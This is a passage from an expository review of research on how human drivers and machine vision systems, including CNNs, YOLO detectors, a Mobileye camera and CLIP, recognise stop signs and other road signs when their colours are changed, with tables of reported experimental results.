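In the black-and-white experiment, observers did better with all ten shapes when they were black on white than when they were white on black. On the road, the contrast depends on the background, so a black stop sign against a bright sky resembles the first condition and a white one against dark trees resembles the second. Markowitz and colleagues recommended a border that contrasts with the sign's face, so that part of the outline is always dark against light. In a separate test with diamonds, circles and squares, sensitivity (d′) rose from 3.11 with the narrowest border to 4.07 with the broadest. A black stop sign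 should also benefit from a broad white border, although the test did not include octagons.

Like the programs that treat a distant octagon as a circle, people sometimes confuse the two shapes. When observers misidentified a circle, they called it an octagon 16.3 per cent of the time, compared with the 11.1 per cent expected if they had spread their errors evenly over the other nine shapes.

Red had a much clearer advantage when the task was to name the colour. In flashes of 30 milliseconds, observers correctly named red 93 per cent of the time, blue 59 per cent and green 55 per cent. At 25 milliseconds, the figures fell to 77, 53 and 36 per cent. Yellow did as well as red in the longest flashes and appeared to do better than any other colour in the shortest ones. The experimenters attributed this to the pale background. Yellow shapes disappeared against it, so an observer who saw nothing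 could safely answer "yellow".

Twelve observers then had to name both the shape and the colour. They got the red octagon right 80 per cent of the time, the green one 47 per cent and the blue one 19 per cent. Of the forty combinations, only a red bar had a higher d′ than the red octagon. These results may rest on very few flashes. All the proportions printed for the red octagon are multiples of a tenth and those for the blue one are multiples of a sixteenth, which suggests that they were shown only ten and sixteen times. Markowitz and colleagues wished for more data. Drivers also don't need to name the colour of a stop sign, and much of the blue octagon's low score probably came from people confusing blue with green.

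People can identify a sign very quickly once they are looking at it. In the second Iowa experiment, 36 people saw a sign for 32, 41 or 49 milliseconds and then chose which of two signs they had seen. Accuracy improved most between 32 and 41 milliseconds, and Brewer and colleagues estimated that the visual processing needed for recognition probably takes less than 50 milliseconds. People made fewer errors with stop-message signs than with the others. An ordinary glance lasts several times longer, so a driver who looks straight at a nearby black stop sign should have ample time to identify it.

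### When colour and shape disagree

A green stop sign poses a problem that a black one does not, because green already means go in traffic. Peschke, Olk and Hilgetag (2013), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go*, measured the effect of this kind of conflict using German pedestrian lights, which show a red standing figure for stop and a green walking figure for go. They showed 20 people the different designs from the former East and West Germany, sometimes in the usual colours and sometimes with red and green swapped. They matched the colours for luminance so that participants could not use brightness as a cue.

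In one task, people pressed a button according to the figure's shape and had to ignore its colour, and in the other they did the reverse. The times below are reaction times divided by accuracy, which lengthens the times of people who answered quickly but carelessly.

| Task | Design | Colour and shape agree | Colour and shape conflict | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to shape | East German | 588 ms | 621 ms | 33 ms |
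| Respond to shape | West German | 599 ms | 649 ms | 50 ms |
| Respond to colour | East German | 532 ms | 558 ms | 26 ms |
| Respond to colour | West German | 537 ms | 544 ms | 7 ms |

The wrong colour slowed responses to shape for both designs. The wrong shape had no statistically significant effect on responses to colour, although the effect for the East German design came close. People also responded about 70 milliseconds faster overall to colour than to shape. Colour was therefore the stronger cue, even when people were trying to ignore it.

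The delays are small in driving terms, since a car at 30 miles per hour covers about 67 centimetres in 50 milliseconds. The figures were large and directly in front of the participants, so the experiment measures hesitation over a signal that a person has already seen, not whether someone would overlook a green octagon at the end of a street.

A black stop sign should cause even less delay, because it lacks the helpful colour but doesn't add a misleading one. Peschke and colleagues did not test the figures in a neutral colour, so the delays they measured combine both effects. A distinctive shape also seems to reduce the delay. People recognised the East German figure, with its hat and outstretched arms, faster than the plainer West German one. The wrong colour also delayed them less with the East German figure, though this difference was not statistically significant. A stop sign, as an octagon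 with a word on it, is at least as distinctive among road signs.

### Understanding the duty to stop

In the third Iowa experiment, 48 people saw road signs on a screen and pressed one of four buttons, for stop, slow down, go left or go right. They took a little over a second on average to respond to signs with a stop message, and slightly longer for the rest. They made only three errors on the ordinary octagonal stop sign, two of which were pressing "slow down". They made that same mistake nine times on a diamond-shaped stop sign.

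Both signs carried the word STOP. On American roads a diamond-shaped sign is a warning, and some people apparently responded to that meaning instead of the word. A familiar shape can therefore weaken a plainly written instruction, and a familiar colour might too. Brewer and colleagues don't make clear whether the diamond was red, so its colour may also have contributed to the errors.

If colour works in the same way, black letters on white are probably a mild case, because regulatory signs already use those colours. Markowitz and colleagues complained that drivers learn nothing from the shape and colour of America's rectangular black-on-white signs and have to rely on the words. A black-on-white stop sign still gives drivers the octagonal shape as a cue.

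Drivers often misunderstand signs that are new to them. Wontorczyk and Gaca (2021), in *Study on the Relationship between Drivers' Personal Characters and Non-Standard Traffic Signs*, asked 369 Polish drivers about regulatory and warning signs that the road authority was trying out. The drivers chose each sign's meaning from a list of five to nine options, with no time limit, and could go back and change their answers. No sign reached 85 per cent correct answers, the usual American criterion for an understandable sign, and only three exceeded 60 per cent. Drivers understood signs with symbols alone better than those that combined symbols and text.

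These signs carried new messages, whereas a black stop sign carries a message drivers already know in a single familiar word, so it would surely score much higher on the same questionnaire. The Polish result is more relevant to a foreign stop sign with an unfamiliar symbol or a word the driver can't read. A questionnaire also can't show whether people take a sign seriously. A visitor to a private estate might read a black stop sign correctly and still wonder whether it was official or decorative.

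### Drivers who see little red

Many drivers have an inherited difficulty telling red from green. It affects about one man in twelve and one woman in two hundred of northern European descent, most of whom still see blues and yellows well. In one severe form, protanopia, the eye lacks the receptors most sensitive to long wavelengths, so red looks dark as well as being hard to distinguish. To people with protanopia, a standard stop sign looks like pale letters on a dark, brownish octagon, fairly similar to a white-on-black sign.

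Britain and the United States license colour-blind people to drive ordinary cars. These drivers can identify a stop sign by cues other than colour, so human drivers evidently don't need to rely much on red. Markowitz and colleagues note that no part of the population seems to have comparable difficulty recognising shapes.

Drivers with protanopia, however, have had a lifetime of practice at recognising stop signs without a strong red cue, rather like the greyscale networks in the German sign competition. A driver with normal colour vision who meets a black stop sign for the first time, after thousands of red ones, is more like a network trained in colour. A driving licence also doesn't show how early someone notices a sign. Red stands out from green leaves by its hue, so people who see little of that difference may well notice even ordinary stop signs later.

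### Attention, habit and the junction

In the laboratory tests, participants are looking for a sign. Real drivers have other things to attend to, and their expectations affect what they see.

In *Feature-Based Attentional Set as a Cause of Traffic Accidents* (2007), Most and Astur had people in a driving simulator follow arrows of one colour, either blue or yellow, from junction to junction. At one junction a motorcycle moved into their path and stopped. Drivers hit it more often when its colour differed from the colour they had been searching for. Similarly, a driver scanning an unfamiliar street for something red could overlook a black octagon in plain view. The simulator exaggerates this risk somewhat, because nobody tells ordinary drivers to search for a single colour, and they have several other cues to a stop sign.

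Familiarity with a route also causes drivers to miss signs. In *Do Familiarity and Expectations Change Perception?* (2007), Martens and Fox had people drive the same simulated route repeatedly over several days. Their glances at the signs became shorter, and when the experimenters changed a priority sign, drivers often failed to respond.

This habit can help as well as harm when stop signs are black. Residents of a housing development know where to stop, and will probably do so whatever colour the sign is. If the owners add a stop sign where there was none, residents may miss it even if it is red. Visitors have no such memory, so they depend most on the sign itself and are most likely to be looking for a red one.

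A crossing road, a painted line, a blocked view or a car approaching from the side still gives a visitor reason to slow down, and a sign right beside the junction probably concerns it. Drivers seem to associate signs closely with the junction. When Brewer and colleagues asked participants to place signs on scale models of two rural junctions, most put the advance warnings much closer to the junction than the national manual recommends, though this may be partly because the models gave no sense of speed.

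The layout of a junction rarely shows who has to give way. At a crossroads where only one of the roads has stop signs, the two roads can look much the same. A driver who misses the sign there may slow down, see a car coming and assume that it will stop.

Even drivers who notice, identify and understand a red stop sign do not always obey it. The Iowa project began by asking why a junction with a standard stop sign, and advance warnings on both sides of the road, would still have a history of collisions caused by drivers failing to stop. Brewer and colleagues also surveyed the state's county engineers, 80 of whom replied. On average, the engineers thought that 97 per cent of drivers understood stop signs but only 26 per cent both understood and obeyed them. These were opinions, and the estimates of obedience ranged from 2 to 95 per cent, so the averages are unreliable measurements. They do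 suggest that experienced engineers saw obedience, the last of the four steps, as the main problem.

Counting the cars that fail to stop at a black, white or blue stop sign would mix drivers who never noticed it with drivers who saw it and rolled through anyway. To separate them, an experimenter would need a red sign at the same junction for comparison, and a record of where each driver first looked at the sign and began to brake. The blank blue and green octagons of 1968 come fairly close to black, white or blue stop signs, but they had no lettering and no road around them.

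## Experiments with altered colours on people, networks and driver-assistance cameras

A recolouring test compares how a person or machine identifies the same sign in its standard colours and in altered ones, with everything else unchanged. Very few of these tests have used stop signs. Researchers have more often recoloured photographs of animals and household objects, and have sometimes shown the same pictures to human volunteers. Most of those experiments date from 2017 to 2020 and used networks much weaker than today's, so their figures are largely outdated.

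### People and networks on the same photographs

In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues had three people and three networks sort colour and greyscale photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, bottle and truck. The people saw each photograph for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patch of visual noise, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on an answer. Each person classified 1,280 different photographs.

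Greyscale lowered accuracy by 4.81 per cent on average for the networks and by 1.88 per cent for the people. The drop was statistically significant for every network but not for the people. The researchers called the networks' drop "not dramatic". Only three people took part, one of them an author of the study, so the result is weak evidence that humans cope better than networks without colour.

Both falls are small compared with the effect of noise. In a companion experiment, a modest amount of random noise reduced the accuracy of VGG-16, one of the three networks, from 89.91 to 44.02 per cent, and that of people from 80.50 to 75.13 per cent. A greyscale photograph keeps its outlines and shading, which were nearly enough for recognising bears and bottles.

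A harsher colour change produced a much wider gap. In *Seeing eye-to-eye*, van Dyck and Gruber (2020) taught 65 people and three networks to tell seven kinds of ape, monkey and lemur apart, using 15 example photographs of each. The networks had already learned to recognise objects from ImageNet, so they needed only some extra training. The researchers then tested both groups on new photographs, including some twisted into a whirl and others covered with a full-strength tint of red, green or blue.

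| | Unaltered | Tinted | Most heavily twisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (median) | 85.7% | 81.0% | 61.9% |
| AlexNet | 76.2% | 38.1% | 33.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 81.0% | 52.4% | 28.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

According to the text of the study, the tint lowered people's scores by 8.09 per cent and the networks' by 39.68 per cent. These figures seem to be differences between averages, because the networks' scores in the table fall by 39.68 points on average, whereas the median for people falls by less than 5. On either measure, the networks' scores fell far more. ResNet-50 did worse on tinted animals than on the most heavily twisted ones, while the tint lowered people's scores about as much as the mildest twist did.

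The samples are tiny, however. Each network saw 21 tinted photographs, and ResNet-50 got five right, where guessing would give three. The drop in the networks' scores was not statistically significant (p = 0.109, against the usual limit of 0.05). The simpler explanation is that there were only three networks. All three got worse, and the test used cannot give a lower p-value with so few. Van Dyck and Gruber instead attribute the result to the large differences between the networks.

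The tint also replaced the animals' real colours with false ones. Networks without the extra training sometimes labelled a green-tinted animal a cucumber. The greyscale test of 2017 is therefore the closer comparison for a black stop sign, while the tinted apes are closer to a green one.

### Why a preference for texture is not a preference for colour

People often cite another experiment as proof that networks neglect shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used a program that repaints one picture in the style of another. It could give a cat the wrinkled grey skin of an elephant, for example. They made 1,280 of these pictures and showed them to people and to four networks, without hinting whether to go by shape or texture.

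Many of the pictures were hard to recognise, so the researchers counted only answers that matched either the shape or the texture. Of these, people's answers matched the shape 95.9 per cent of the time. All four networks matched the texture more often than the shape, with shape accounting for 42.9 per cent of such answers from AlexNet, 31.2 per cent from GoogLeNet, 22.1 per cent from ResNet-50 and 17.2 per cent from VGG-16.

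Texture here means a pattern whose statistics stay the same across a region, such as fur or a wall of identical bottles. It doesn't depend on hue, so elephant skin looks just as wrinkled in a greyscale photograph. The same study tested people and networks on greyscale versions of 160 photographs of single objects against a white background, and both recognised almost all of them. The test was easy because the researchers had kept only objects that all four networks already recognised in colour. The networks did much worse on black silhouettes or line drawings of the same objects, which remove texture as well as colour.

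The experiment therefore doesn't show how much a network relies on red. The repainting program also carries over some of the second picture's colours, so the preference for texture may include a little preference for colour.

A stop sign's face has hardly any texture, and painting it black instead of red doesn't change that. The result still matters because a network that is poor at recognising overall outlines has less to rely on when the red is gone. These networks tended to make little use of large-scale shapes such as the octagon. They might make better use of the letters, which are smaller, more local patterns.

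### No colour compared with the wrong colour

Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020), in *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, separated two changes that the tint had combined. They trained networks on ordinary colour photographs and tested them on three versions of new photographs: correctly coloured ("congruent"), greyscale, and wrongly coloured ("incongruent"). They made the wrong colours by moving each pixel's green value to the red channel, its blue value to the green and its red value to the blue.

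This recolouring would turn a stop sign's red of (180, 30, 40) into (30, 40, 180), a strong blue, and leave white and black unchanged. The wrongly coloured images are therefore a fair stand-in for Hawaii's blue stop signs, and the greyscale images for a white-on-black sign.

The table gives the accuracy of an 18-layer ResNet on four of the six image collections. Singh and colleagues trained the network either from scratch or starting from a version pretrained on ImageNet.

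| Images | Training | Correct colours | Greyscale | Wrong colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, 102 kinds | From scratch | 92.0% | 16.9% | 9.7% |
| Flowers, 102 kinds | Pre-trained | 97.4% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Birds, 200 kinds | From scratch | 61.4% | 12.4% | 6.0% |
| Birds, 200 kinds | Pre-trained | 77.4% | 31.0% | 17.6% |
| Cats and dogs, 37 breeds | From scratch | 68.6% | 47.8% | 31.8% |
| Cats and dogs, 37 breeds | Pre-trained | 88.5% | 72.1% | 61.6% |
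| Animals and vehicles, 10 kinds | From scratch | 70.3% | 64.1% | 52.5% |
| Animals and vehicles, 10 kinds | Pre-trained | 88.1% | 80.6% | 73.5% |

Wrong colours reduced accuracy more than missing colours in every row, as the two-cue example of a stop-sign classifier would predict. Without colour, the network trained from scratch on flowers lost more than four fifths of its accuracy, while the one trained on animals and vehicles lost less than a tenth. Three other network designs showed much the same pattern, so a network's reliance on colour seems to come mostly from the images.

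Singh and colleagues suggest that the number of classes may matter, since the collections with the fewest classes were least affected. They also suggest that colour may identify some things, such as flowers, better than others, such as cars. Stop signs resemble flowers in this respect. But a sign recogniser has fewer classes to separate than a bird recogniser, and road signs have simpler outlines than birds, so it isn't obvious which row of the table applies to stop signs.

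Pre-training raised the score on greyscale images of flowers from 16.9 to 64.8 per cent. This is mildly encouraging, because developers commonly start from a pre-trained network.

In another experiment, the researchers trained the network on images with randomly shuffled colour channels, then gave it a final round of training on normal images. It scored 97.2 per cent on correctly coloured flowers and almost as well, 96.2 per cent, on wrongly coloured ones, but only 85.4 per cent on greyscale ones. By analogy, a detector that has learned to accept blue and green stop signs might still have some trouble with a black one.

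### A detector that still recognised a green stop sign

Riya, Hoque and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Real-Life Traffic Sign Alteration on YOLOv7*, came close to testing a recoloured stop sign. They took a pre-trained YOLOv7 object detector and trained it further on European street photographs to detect traffic lights, stop signs, pedestrian crossings and speed-limit signs. They then changed the colour, shape and wording of signs and recorded the detector's confidence scores.

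The detector still identified a green octagon with the word STOP as a stop sign, with a confidence above 0.8. It was just as confident about a red octagon with KFC, the fast-food chain's name, in place of STOP. Neither the red colour nor the word STOP was therefore necessary, at least when the sign was an octagon and had the other feature. Riya and colleagues take the green sign as evidence that shape is a core feature for the detector. Their test with simulated snow supports this, because covering a relatively small area at the top of the octagon could prevent detection, while covering the same amount at the bottom did not.

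However, when Riya and colleagues varied the amounts of red, green and blue in the signs, the detector's confidence in stop signs and speed-limit signs changed with the background colour and dropped furthest as the red value approached zero. They plot this drop but give no number for it. Confidence in traffic lights stayed high in every colour, which they attribute to the variety of colours in the training photographs.

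That end of the curve may be the closest that published work comes to measuring a black stop sign. Lowering the red value of a typical sign face, RGB (180, 30, 40), to zero without changing green or blue gives (0, 30, 40), which is almost black. It is unclear whether the researchers held green and blue fixed, so the match is only suggestive.

The drop is also hard to reconcile with the result for the green sign, since pure green contains no red either. The sign's green may have contained some red. Or perhaps confidence fell from nearly 1 to a little over 0.8, which would be a real drop but still leave the sign well above a typical threshold. A bright green face would also have a higher luminance than a nearly black one, and the detector may have responded to that difference.

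The green result is less reassuring than it seems, because the detector had only four classes to choose from and no other sign among them was octagonal or had a word on it. A detector that must also distinguish yield signs, "do not enter" signs and dozens of others has more ways to misclassify a stop sign. But a short list of classes doesn't prevent a detector from missing a sign altogether, and this one did detect the green sign.

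The baseline is also based on little data, because the validation images contained only nine labelled stop signs. The detector found all nine, but a detector that missed a quarter of all stop signs would do the same about 7.5 per cent of the time, if each detection were independent. Riya and colleagues also wanted to train on American signs but lacked a good collection of them.

### A camera that accepted every colour

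In *MobilBye*, Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues (2019) tested the Mobileye 630 PRO, a commercial driver-assistance camera that drivers mount behind the windscreen. It reads traffic signs and shows them on a small display, but it doesn't steer or brake. The researchers projected speed-limit signs onto a white screen from 2.5 metres away and drove a Renault Captur fitted with the camera straight towards the screen at about 25 kilometres per hour.

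The researchers first projected a speed-limit sign in its true colours to check that the camera recognised it, and then in other colours. The camera accepted every version they tried, including a black-and-white one. When they put the speed limit on a triangle, a rectangle, a pentagon, a hexagon, a star, an arrow and an irregular polygon, the camera recognised none of them. They concluded that it relies only on shape. It must also use the digits, since it displays the speed limit, but the test suggests that colour counted for little or nothing.

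In *bAdvertisement*, Nassi, Shams and colleagues (2022) repeated the 2019 colour test with the same model of camera and car, at the same speed and with the projector at the same distance. Three of the four researchers had also worked on the earlier test. The camera again accepted every recoloured sign, including designs in colours that no real sign uses. The researchers also report one example in which Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, recognised a sign made only by lowering the green value of parts of a plain grey background.

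The replication would have been stronger if an independent group had done it. Neither study reports how many colours the researchers tried or how many times they drove at each sign, so a camera that missed one recoloured sign in ten might still have seemed to recognise them all. Projected images also look different from paint or reflective sheeting in daylight. The experiments don't show why colour made no difference. The software may have learned to ignore it, or the camera may have recorded little of it.

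The bigger problem is that these were speed-limit signs, which outside North America usually have black digits on a white disc, with red only in the ring around the edge. If the digits stayed black on white in the colourless version, only the ring changed, from dark red to dark grey or black, whereas removing the red from a stop sign changes most of its face.

Speed-limit signs also vary more in real life than stop signs do. Many motorways have electronic ones with pale digits on a black panel, and some countries use a yellow disc. A company that sells cameras in many countries has good reason to make its software recognise all of these, and its training photographs probably include many of them. The YOLOv7 test shows the same effect on a small scale, because the detector coped best with colour changes in traffic lights, the only class that came in several colours.

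The Mobileye tests show that a product in use in 2019 could recognise a familiar sign without its usual colour, which is evidence against the idea that machine vision in general needs red. They do not show whether the same camera would have recognised a black stop sign, and a newer Mobileye system could behave differently.

### The gap between people and machines since 2025

The old finding that people cope far better than networks with altered images no longer holds in general. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested 58 vision models and 19 people on photographs with six unusual distortions. One cut the picture into bent vertical strips, and another lightened and darkened it in a chequerboard pattern. They designed these distortions because models now train on huge collections of web images that already include many blurred and noisy pictures, so a test with ordinary blur no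 longer shows how a model handles something new.

The best models matched or beat the best human observers overall. They were far ahead on the chequerboard and on pictures partly covered by stickers or geometric shapes, and about level on the rest. However, people did better than every model on the most severe vertical strips. None of the six distortions was a simple recolouring, though the geometric shapes also changed the picture's overall colours. If blurred pictures are common on the web, black-and-white photographs must be too, and some of them will show stop signs. A model trained on pictures from the web is therefore more likely than the networks of 2017 to have had colourless stop signs in its training data.

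Even highly accurate models can fail on different pictures from the ones people get wrong. Li and colleagues measured how far the errors of models and people overlapped, on a scale where 0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means identical errors. The scores ranged from 0 to about 0.4. A model could therefore be more accurate than people on average and still miss a black stop sign that almost any driver would recognise.

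Models' errors also tend to be more one-sided than people's. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) compares people with 15 modern networks and finds that, at every level of accuracy, the networks more often mistake one kind of object for another without making the reverse mistake. For example, a recogniser might take a black-on-white stop sign for a speed-limit sign but never take a speed-limit sign for a stop sign. A single accuracy score would not show this imbalance.

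Training can change networks' preference for texture. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) puts the human preference for shape at 0.96 out of 1, unchanged since 2018. The networks in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) came close to the human range after training on images modelled on how a child's eyesight develops.

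Few tests have examined colour itself, and no published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare a current detector's output on the same stop sign in red and in black. *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics* (2026) compared YOLO models on distorted images and included a hue shift among the distortions. It left the hue shift out of its tests on COCO, a large public collection of labelled photographs, because the shift would produce unnatural results such as unrealistic skin tones. COCO's 80 object categories include stop signs, which the shift would have turned blue or green. *ColorBench* (2025), which tests vision-language models, does apply hue shifts, to 493 images of many kinds.

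A recent robotics experiment suggests that colour can still cause trouble. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026), a robot had to pick up a red or a pink object as instructed. It succeeded 65 per cent of the time in normal light and 20 per cent under lighting designed to mislead it. Simple training on altered colours reduced its success in normal light to 50 per cent, mostly because it picked up the object of the wrong colour. Learning to ignore colour can therefore make a system worse at tasks that depend on it, though recognising a stop sign need not be such a task.

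### Colour as a shortcut on the German signs

Most recent work on the German benchmark, where the best program had already outperformed the average human volunteer by 2011, has used standard colours. *Comparing Performance of Preprocessing Techniques for Traffic Sign Recognition Using a HOG-SVM* compared four ways of preparing the images for a conventional edge-based classifier, which was right about 88 to 91 per cent of the time. Using hue helped least, which fits the earlier success of greyscale networks on the same signs.

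Newer network designs don't necessarily recognise signs better. Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, trained five designs on the benchmark and scored them by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed signs and false identifications. The scores ranged from 0.831 for a small ResNet to 0.985 for M3, a simple convolutional network. A vision transformer, a more recent type of design, scored 0.917. F1 is not the same as accuracy, so these scores can't be compared directly with the human average.

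Dankworth and colleagues also deliberately gave networks a colour shortcut. They pasted a small coloured rectangle into the training images, a different one for each class of sign, so that a network could get the right answer without using the sign itself. They then tested the networks on the original data, apparently without the rectangles.

| Network | Trained on normal signs | Trained with coloured rectangles |
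|---|---|---|
| M3 | 0.985 | 0.989 |
| VGG-16 | 0.880 | 0.689 |
| LeNet-5 | 0.968 | 0.522 |
| Small ResNet | 0.831 | 0.296 |
| Vision transformer | 0.917 | 0.132 |

A pasted rectangle is a cruder cue than the red of a stop sign, and a network may have used its position as well as its colour. Four of the five networks still came to depend heavily on the rectangle, even though every image contained a complete road sign. M3 and LeNet-5 scored less than two points apart on normal signs, but one of them lost nothing while the other lost almost half its score.

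## Rare sign designs and vision-language models

Recognisers may have trouble with black stop signs partly because their training data contains so few. Collections of road-sign photographs are long-tailed, with a few kinds of sign making up most of the images and many others appearing only a handful of times. Training lowers the total error over all the images, so a rare design has little influence on what a network learns. Developers may then overlook the weakness, because a few failures barely change an average over thousands of signs.

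### What ten signs in 10,000 can change

The two-cue program described earlier gives a rough idea of how much rare signs influence training. Suppose its 10,000 training images include ten stop signs without colour, with inputs (0, 1), and the weights on colour and shape have reached 2 and 1. The program assigns the wrong answer a probability of 0.27 for each colourless sign and 0.007 for every other image, so each colourless sign contributes about 40 times as much to the change in the shape weight. But the other images outnumber the colourless signs by 999 to 1, so the ten signs together account for only about 4 per cent of that change.

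Longer training changes this balance. If the weights double to 4 and 2, the program makes almost no error on ordinary images, and the ten colourless signs push the shape weight more than twice as hard as all the others combined. Rare signs can therefore eventually correct such a small program. A large network can also remove its last few errors by memorising those ten photographs, backgrounds included, and may then do no better on a new black stop sign.

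A recogniser's overall test score barely changes if it fails on a rare sign design. Suppose a test set contains 9,990 ordinary signs and ten black stop signs, and a recogniser gets 99 per cent of the ordinary ones right. It scores 99.0 per cent if it also recognises all ten black signs, and 98.9 per cent if it misses them all. Chance would typically produce a difference of about 0.1 percentage points between one set of 10,000 signs and another.

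Scoring each kind of sign separately helps only a little, because black stop signs are grouped with all the others. If a test set has 500 stop signs and ten are black, missing all ten lowers the score only from 99 to 97 per cent. Developers have to score the black signs by themselves, and they need more than ten examples, because a system that recognises all ten could still have a failure rate of up to 26 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. A carmaker might gather more examples from cars already on the road.

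### A million signs in 454 categories

Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, broke the average down into harder cases. They assembled TS-1M, a collection of 1,267,558 images of signs in 454 categories, from published datasets and other public sources around the world. Nearly a quarter of the images are copies of others, altered by rotation, blurring, or changes in brightness, contrast or saturation. The saturation changes may have produced some washed-out reds, but a black sign face differs much more from the standard red.

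The researchers compared 19 models. Ten were supervised networks, which learn from labelled images. Five were self-supervised networks, which first learn from unlabelled images, for example by filling in hidden patches. Four were vision-language models, which learn from images and text together. The researchers then fine-tuned all 19 models by training them further on TS-1M.

One test covered only categories with fewer than 40 test images. Zhao and colleagues split every category between training and testing in the same ratio, so these categories also had fewer than about 180 training images each. Another test used only images smaller than 30 by 30 pixels, which is about how large a standard stop sign appears at 50 metres from the camera in the earlier example.

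To test the models on unfamiliar regions, the researchers held out each of ten existing datasets in turn. When they held out the American dataset, they also removed every other American image from the fine-tuning set, then fine-tuned each model on the rest and tested it on the American signs. One of the ten datasets covers the whole world, so they could remove only that dataset.

| Model | Type | All test signs | Rare categories | Small images | Held-out datasets |
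|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Supervised | 92.6% | 83.8% | 87.7% | 89.0% |
| ConvNeXt | Supervised | 94.3% | 87.8% | 90.9% | 91.4% |
| MAE | Self-supervised | 91.6% | 81.3% | 83.3% | 87.6% |
| SimMIM | Self-supervised | 94.0% | 87.1% | 90.0% | 90.8% |
| LLaVA | Vision-language | 94.1% | 86.6% | 89.3% | 90.4% |
| BLIP | Vision-language | 94.5% | 88.2% | 91.8% | 90.0% |
| CLIP | Vision-language | 95.3% | 92.9% | 93.1% | 93.5% |

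ResNet-50's score drops by almost nine points on rare categories, while CLIP's drops by only 2.4. CLIP made fewer than half as many errors as ResNet-50 on those categories and came first on nine of the ten held-out datasets. Learning from text can't fully explain CLIP's results, because LLaVA also learned from text and did slightly worse than ConvNeXt in every column. Zhao and colleagues point out that the models also differ in design, in earlier training and in how they were adapted to the task.

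The regional test was probably easier for CLIP than for the other models, because removing Polish signs from the fine-tuning set didn't remove them from the huge collection of internet images CLIP had already trained on. CLIP scored 97.2 per cent on Polish signs, against 88.1 per cent for the best model that had not learned from text. Its lead was much smaller on American signs, at 95.5 per cent against 95.2.

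A rare category also differs from a rare design. Each rare category in TS-1M has its own label, and its training images presumably show the sign's normal design. A black stop sign, if TS-1M contains any, would share the label "stop" with a great many red ones. The results suggest that CLIP needs fewer examples to learn a new kind of sign, but they don't show how it handles an unusual version of a common one.

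Zhao and colleagues also tested the models by driving a vehicle with cameras and a laser scanner along about 1.4 kilometres of university roads. The fine-tuned CLIP classified each sign the system detected, LLaVA wrote out the rule for drivers, and the software placed 34 signs on a three-dimensional map. The experiment shows that the parts can work together. The study's main text gives no accuracy for the experiment, and any figure based on 34 signs would have been rough.

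### How CLIP matches a picture to a sentence

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two networks. One converts an image into a list of numbers, f, and the other converts a piece of text into a list of the same length, g. The program then calculates their cosine similarity:

s = (f · g) / (‖f‖ ‖g‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom divides by the lengths of the lists, treated as arrows, so s depends only on the angle between the arrows. The value of s is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

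CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, according to *Color in Visual-Language Models* (Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell, 2025). Training raised the similarity between each image and its own caption and lowered the image's similarity to other captions.

To classify a sign, a developer writes a sentence for each possible answer, and CLIP picks the one most similar to the image. Suppose the similarities are 0.28 for "a stop sign", 0.25 for "a speed limit sign" and 0.22 for "a yield sign". CLIP divides them by a number called the temperature, roughly 0.01 in the released versions, and applies softmax. The resulting confidences are about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.002, so a slight difference in similarity can look like near certainty.

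A vision-language model such as CLIP might recognise a black stop sign. Its training pictures from the web probably include some colourless stop signs, as well as cartoons and toys with "stop sign" in their captions, so it may recognise a wider range of designs than a model trained only on street scenes. CLIP can also recognise written words, and the word STOP is still on the sign.

There is good evidence that vision-language models read the words in images. In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used the Stroop test from psychology, which shows the name of one colour printed in another, such as RED in blue ink. On 90 such images, CLIP picked the right word 97.8 per cent of the time but the right ink colour only 20 per cent. SigLIP-2, a newer model of the same type, scored 100 per cent on words and about 5 per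 cent on ink colour. In a much larger Stroop test on white backgrounds, Arias and colleagues asked CLIP for the ink colour, and 81.1 per cent of its answers gave the written word instead.

Contrast between the letters and their background matters more for reading than hue does. When Teker and colleagues made the letters fainter, the share of CLIP's answers that followed the word fell from 88 to 68 per cent, and to zero once the letters had vanished into the background. White letters contrast more with black than with red, so on this evidence a white-on-black stop sign should be at least as readable as a standard one. But the words in these tests were large and on plain backgrounds, whereas the letters on a stop sign 100 metres away are about five pixels high.

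CLIP's broader representation of stop signs is harder to rely on. Zhao and colleagues found that, before fine-tuning, CLIP correctly classified only 6.6 per cent of the signs in TS-1M. That is far better than guessing among 454 categories but too inaccurate for use in a car. The average may understate CLIP's accuracy on stop signs, which surely appear in internet captions much more often than most of the other categories. Fine-tuning raised the score to about 95 per cent, but it could also teach the model to depend on red if nearly all the stop signs in the fine-tuning data are red.

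Adding descriptions of the scene and the traffic rule to the category names reduced the fine-tuned CLIP's accuracy from 95.5 to 67.4 per cent, but models fine-tuned with such descriptions did well.

A developer could add "a black stop sign" to the list of sentences without new training. It is unclear how much this would help, because CLIP seems to handle the words black, white and grey poorly. Arias and colleagues tested it on pictures of a black, white or grey shape on a coloured background. When asked for the shape's colour, CLIP chose the background's colour more than 99 per cent of the time.

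### What models report about recoloured objects

When an object has an unusual colour, a model might rely on the colour in the image or on what it has learned about how such objects usually look. Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels Versus Priors*, tested this with Visual CounterFact, a set of photographs that includes 575 everyday objects, each shown in its normal colour and in an altered one, such as a strawberry turned blue. They usually changed the hue but not the saturation or brightness.

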